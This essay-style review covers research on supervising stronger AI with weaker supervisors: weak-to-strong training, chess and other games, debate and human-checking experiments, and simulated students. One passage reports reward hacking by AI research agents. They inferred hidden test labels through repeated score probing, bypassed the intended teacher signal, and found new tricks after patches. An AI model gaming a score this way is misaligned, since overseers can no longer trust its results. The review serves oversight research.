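Burns and colleagues' study best shows how much the task matters, because it used related models throughout. It tested them on chess puzzles, on two-answer questions adapted from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, and on reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot replies people will prefer. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to real supervision, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

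| Task | PGR with plain weak labels | Effect of bootstrapping | Best method they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even for very large gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Small improvement | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero to above 0.4, depending on the gap | Clear improvement | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | None | Extra training on chat text |

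Bootstrapping helped in chess because PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student grew. On the other tasks, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the gap grew, so there was little to gain from dividing the gap into smaller steps.

The confidence loss lets a student disagree with its supervisor. For a question with two answers, the student minimizes

(1 − α)·CE(f, weak label) + α·CE(f, f̂)

where f is the student's predicted probability, f̂ is its own answer rounded to a definite yes or no, and CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. Suppose the student favours yes and the supervisor firmly says no. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability of yes towards 0. With α set to 0.75, the penalty is smallest at 75%, so the student can keep its answer.

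On the language datasets Burns and colleagues used, this loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, likely because it reinforces the student's existing predictions, including the wrong ones.

On reward modelling, further training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

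Burns and colleagues list the poor result on reward modelling as an open question. One possible reason is that a strong model can work out the right answer to a chess puzzle for itself, whereas a preference label records what a particular rater happened to like. Someone who had run only the chess experiment would have expected too much from bootstrapping. They would also have concluded that larger students use less of their ability, when the opposite happened on the language datasets.

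### Two ways the tests may be too easy

Imitation saliency is one of two differences that Burns and colleagues identify between their experiments and the supervision of a superhuman system. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If such a model is trained on human judgements, the easiest thing for it to learn may be to predict those judgements, including the mistakes. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting the small models that supervised them, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Human errors could be much easier for future models to copy.

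The other difference is pretraining leakage. The strong models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out something that was already in the training data. A superhuman system may have skills that no person has ever demonstrated, and those may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, the researchers used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise a newer vision model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

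Rated games can help with both problems, though probably not with the same student. Karvonen's small chess models learned from human games and could estimate a player's skill, so a student like that has probably already learned how weak players go wrong. If weak players then supervised it, it could easily copy their mistakes. Leela Chess Zero avoids the leakage problem because it learned by playing itself, without human examples of superhuman play, but it wasn't trained to predict what people do.

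An experimenter could try to combine the two by training one network on both self-play and human games, with a label for the kind of player. The experimenter would then give it the weak supervisors' moves without that label. If the network responded by playing like a 1200-rated person, it would be imitating people instead of using its superhuman skill. This would be a stricter test than either existing kind of student allows, although the only right kind of answer would still be a good chess move.

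### Automated researchers and a problem with one score

Weak-to-strong training has since done far better on human preferences, in research done by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR for two small open models, a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong student with 4 billion. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, run experiments and share findings with the others. It submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score.

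Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the same chat preference data, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days, and 800 hours of work in total, the agents reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

That compares with a PGR of about 0.1 for reward modelling in 2023. The models and data were different, so the difference between the two figures isn't an exact measure of the improvement, but a weak early result on an open-ended task can evidently be improved.

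The agents' methods carried over only in part. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results on two tasks that the agents had not used while developing them:

| Method | PGR on checking maths | PGR on checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The second method relied on the strong student's first guesses, which were much worse for code than for maths. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original setting. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, since they tried only a simple way of asking for its preference.

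Even the 0.97 may be somewhat too high. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. They also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks and disqualified the entries they caught. When they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks.

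The agents had a clear goal and a reliable score, as a chess program does, but without a game's fixed rules they could also act on the system that produced the score. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems have no single measure of success.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study, covered a wider range of problems while keeping clear measurements. It used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten known alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers needed a way to measure each failure before the agents could start, so the study doesn't cover failures that nobody has yet characterized.

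### People checking answers in words

The experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned an unreliable chatbot, is the best-known positive result for human supervisors outside games.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| People with the chatbot, combined by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
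| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants learned to ask for single facts before asking for an answer, to restart the conversation when they suspected an error, and to ask for quotations they could find in the text. Access to the chatbot also made them too confident. When the combined vote on an exam question was at its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

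It isn't clear that these methods of questioning caused the improvement. *Confirmation bias*, a 2026 study that reanalysed the transcripts, suggests a simpler explanation for the exam questions: people answered what they knew and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. A rough calculation on this basis gives almost exactly the scores observed for people alone and people with the chatbot. If people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, they score 43 + 57/4, or about 57%. If they instead accept the answers of a chatbot that is right 57% of the time when asked directly, they score 43 + 0.57 × 57, or about 75%.

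The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the chatbot is no less accurate on the other questions. Still, it shows that people could get this result without any skill at catching the chatbot's errors. The same reasoning predicts about 72% on the reading questions, but people reached 77%, so something else probably contributed to that result.

In the transcripts, people who had asked fewer questions were more often right on the exam task, and those who had asked none did best. This fits the simpler explanation, but people may also have asked more about harder exam questions. There was no such pattern on the reading task.

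The study's experiments found no benefit from similar help. In one, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people using it were right 69% of the time. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check. They scored 73%, and those without suggestions scored 74%. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

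Doing research made participants more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. When they found nothing that contradicted an answer, many took this as support for it. In chess, a novice could make the same mistake by looking for a refutation of a bad move, failing to find one and concluding that the move is sound. Chess experiments on advice should therefore report the score a player would get by accepting every suggestion, since even careful checking adds nothing if the player doesn't beat that score.

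Debate helped human judges more in a newer experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology. Each judge chose before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one side and answered questions, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

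These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The debate clearly improved some judges' answers, but their final accuracy may have been little better than chance. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit transferred to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test gives little support for this (p = 1.0). Combining several judges' answers, with more weight given to confident judges, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

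Language models that judged the same kind of debate had mixed results. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The models had less room to improve than the people did because they started from much higher scores. Even so, using a weak model in place of a human judge could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about whether debate helps people.

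### Between games and ordinary work

Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, like chess and Go, but its players also negotiate in ordinary language. Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online Diplomacy league and scored more than twice the human average. It predicted what the other players would do and chose its own moves using a search that stayed close to human play, like the one Jacob and colleagues had applied to chess and Go. A language model then wrote messages to fit those plans, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have hurt Cicero's position.

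Cicero shows that methods developed on board games can work in a setting with language and shifting alliances. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because the final score measures how well Cicero played but not whether a given message was honest. Researchers can compare Cicero's promises with its later actions, but a broken promise may be a lie or a sincere plan that changed. Cicero's records include the plan behind each message, which would help to distinguish these cases, but a supervisor of another system may not have such records.

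Competitive programmers are also rated, and their work is closer to an ordinary job than chess or Go is. Codeforces, a competition website, rates people with a system similar to Elo and rates each problem too. Hidden tests decide whether a program works, so no stronger programmer is needed to check it. In early 2025 OpenAI reported a rating of 2724 for its model o3, above 99.8% of competitors, and later systems are better. Programmers of known skill could therefore review code from a much stronger AI system, as chess players could review an engine's moves.

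Codeforces, unlike chess, also records rated people's attempts to find faults in someone else's work. In many contests, participants may read a rival's program and submit an input to make it fail, which the site calls a hack. Each attempt has a definite result. Researchers could use these attempts to measure how well skill at writing programs predicts skill at finding faults in them, and how quickly success falls as the author's rating rises above the reader's. Participants choose which programs to attack, though, so a fair comparison would need some programs assigned at random.

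Contest problems are still short and precisely stated. Hidden tests can also miss a fault that appears on only one input, the kind that models in the Backdoor Code game had to plant. Most professional programming involves deciding what the program should do, and a passing test doesn't show whether that decision was right.

Forecasters work on open-ended questions, and researchers can score their forecasts against what happens, without needing anyone who forecasts better. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

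Outcomes depend so much on luck that they take a long time to become a useful answer key. If the true chance of each event is 80%, someone who always says 80% beats someone who always says 70% by only 0.01 per question on average. Chance typically moves the difference by 0.08 on a single question, so telling the two apart would take about 250 independent questions. In chess, by contrast, an engine can grade hundreds of moves in a few minutes.

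The best AI systems now forecast about as well as teams of professional forecasters, so there is not yet a large gap to study between AI and the best humans. Ordinary people and weaker models could still act as the supervisor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests also using forecasting to test whether agents can combine related estimates. If two safety checks each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when the failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time when they have the same cause. An agent that gets each estimate right but ignores the connection could underestimate the risk of both checks failing by a factor of ten.

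### Asking a language model to act like a student

A model such as Maia-3 can stand in for players of a given rating because it learned from millions of their moves. Most kinds of work have no such model, and researchers often just tell a language model to act like someone less skilled. School exams are a good way to test how well this imitation matches real people, since many come with statistics on how real students did.

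Simple instructions barely make a model weaker. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told more than 20 models to answer as weak, average or strong students. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 answered 92.4% of SAT maths questions correctly when it was given no role, and 91.4% when told to answer as a weak student.

The models also struggled with different questions than people did. Of the medical licensing questions in the hardest third for people, about 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. When Li and colleagues asked the models to estimate difficulty directly, the models' rankings correlated with the real ones at only 0.28 on average. For GPT-5, averaging its estimates from different roles raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but the researchers attribute this to reduced noise rather than successful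 role-play.

Results for younger students were similar. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), Norwegian pupils answered 68.7% of the questions in a reading test correctly, while models told to act like them scored close to 100%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any leading model did. More capable models were worse at simulating the pupils.

Random guessing would be useless as a substitute for a pupil. A simulator has to miss the questions a pupil would miss, and a realistic total score doesn't show that it does. A weakened engine has the same problem, since it loses about as often as a person but makes different mistakes.

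Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Take Out Your Calculators*. They had open models role-play classrooms of American students at four levels of ability, and compared the results with national statistics for 631 maths questions. The share of simulated students who solved each question correlated with the real share at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12.

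This contradicts the other studies less than it seems to. A correlation measures whether the model ranks the questions correctly. If every simulated student did 20 percentage points better than a real one, the correlation could still be perfect. These simulated students could help a teacher choose test questions, but they would be a poor substitute for a weak supervisor because they would make too few mistakes.

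Acquaye and colleagues found that models weaker at maths were often better at simulating students, but weakness can't be the only reason. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters solved 83% of the questions itself, and its simulated eighth graders reached a correlation of 0.72. A small Llama 3 model solved 81%, but its correlation was only 0.44. Models with almost the same ability can therefore differ greatly as simulators, so an experimenter would need to check each one against real people.

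Training simulators on real students' work helps, as training on human games did in chess. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, found that prompted models imitated students in real maths tutoring sessions poorly, while fine-tuned models did much better but were still limited. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulator on one learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner, much like the Maia networks tuned to individual players. But matching past answers doesn't show how the learner would respond to new advice. To find out, researchers would have to give the same advice to the simulator and to real students.

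### Why start with games, and how they can mislead

The best argument for games is that some questions are almost impossible to study elsewhere. When a language model gives a weak answer, researchers usually can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or isn't using it. Jiao and colleagues chose chess to avoid this problem, since ratings measure skill and a program can label exactly what is on the board. Experience with games also helps researchers design better experiments elsewhere. The grandmaster study's lack of a control group is easy to see, for example, and the same mistake would do as much harm in a study of doctors or lawyers.

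A method that fails in games may still work on harder tasks. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the PGR with the smallest supervisors was close to zero in chess but above 0.2 on language tasks. A general language model has probably read far more about ethics and everyday life than about chess tactics, so chess was not the easiest task for its supervisor, even though it had the simplest rules. Researchers should look for the cause of a failure in chess before they drop the method.

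A chess novice may not understand a plan but can recognize checkmate. In open-ended work, supervisors can be wrong about the goal itself, for example when they prefer a reassuring medical answer to a correct one. More careful play-outs or better move scores can't reveal that kind of mistake. Human experts may also share the supervisors' misconceptions, whereas an engine's evaluations aren't biased toward agreeing with people. Those evaluations can still be badly wrong when an opponent looks for the engine's weaknesses, as KataGo's losses showed.

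A reasonable next step after games is a task whose answer exists but is hidden from everyone taking part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes having non-experts work with AI agents on research problems that were solved after the agents' training data ended, and comparing their results with the known ones. Experimenters could vary the non-experts' skill and how they review the agents' work, just as they could choose chess players with different ratings.

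Published results would be a less complete answer key than an engine. Each shows one approach that worked, so a reviewer might mark a different and equally good approach as a failure. Failed projects are seldom published, but they are the ones where a supervisor most needs to notice that something is wrong. Few finished projects are also recent enough to be absent from the latest models' training data. Using weaker models with older training data would make more projects usable, but people would then be supervising a system that is less far ahead of them.
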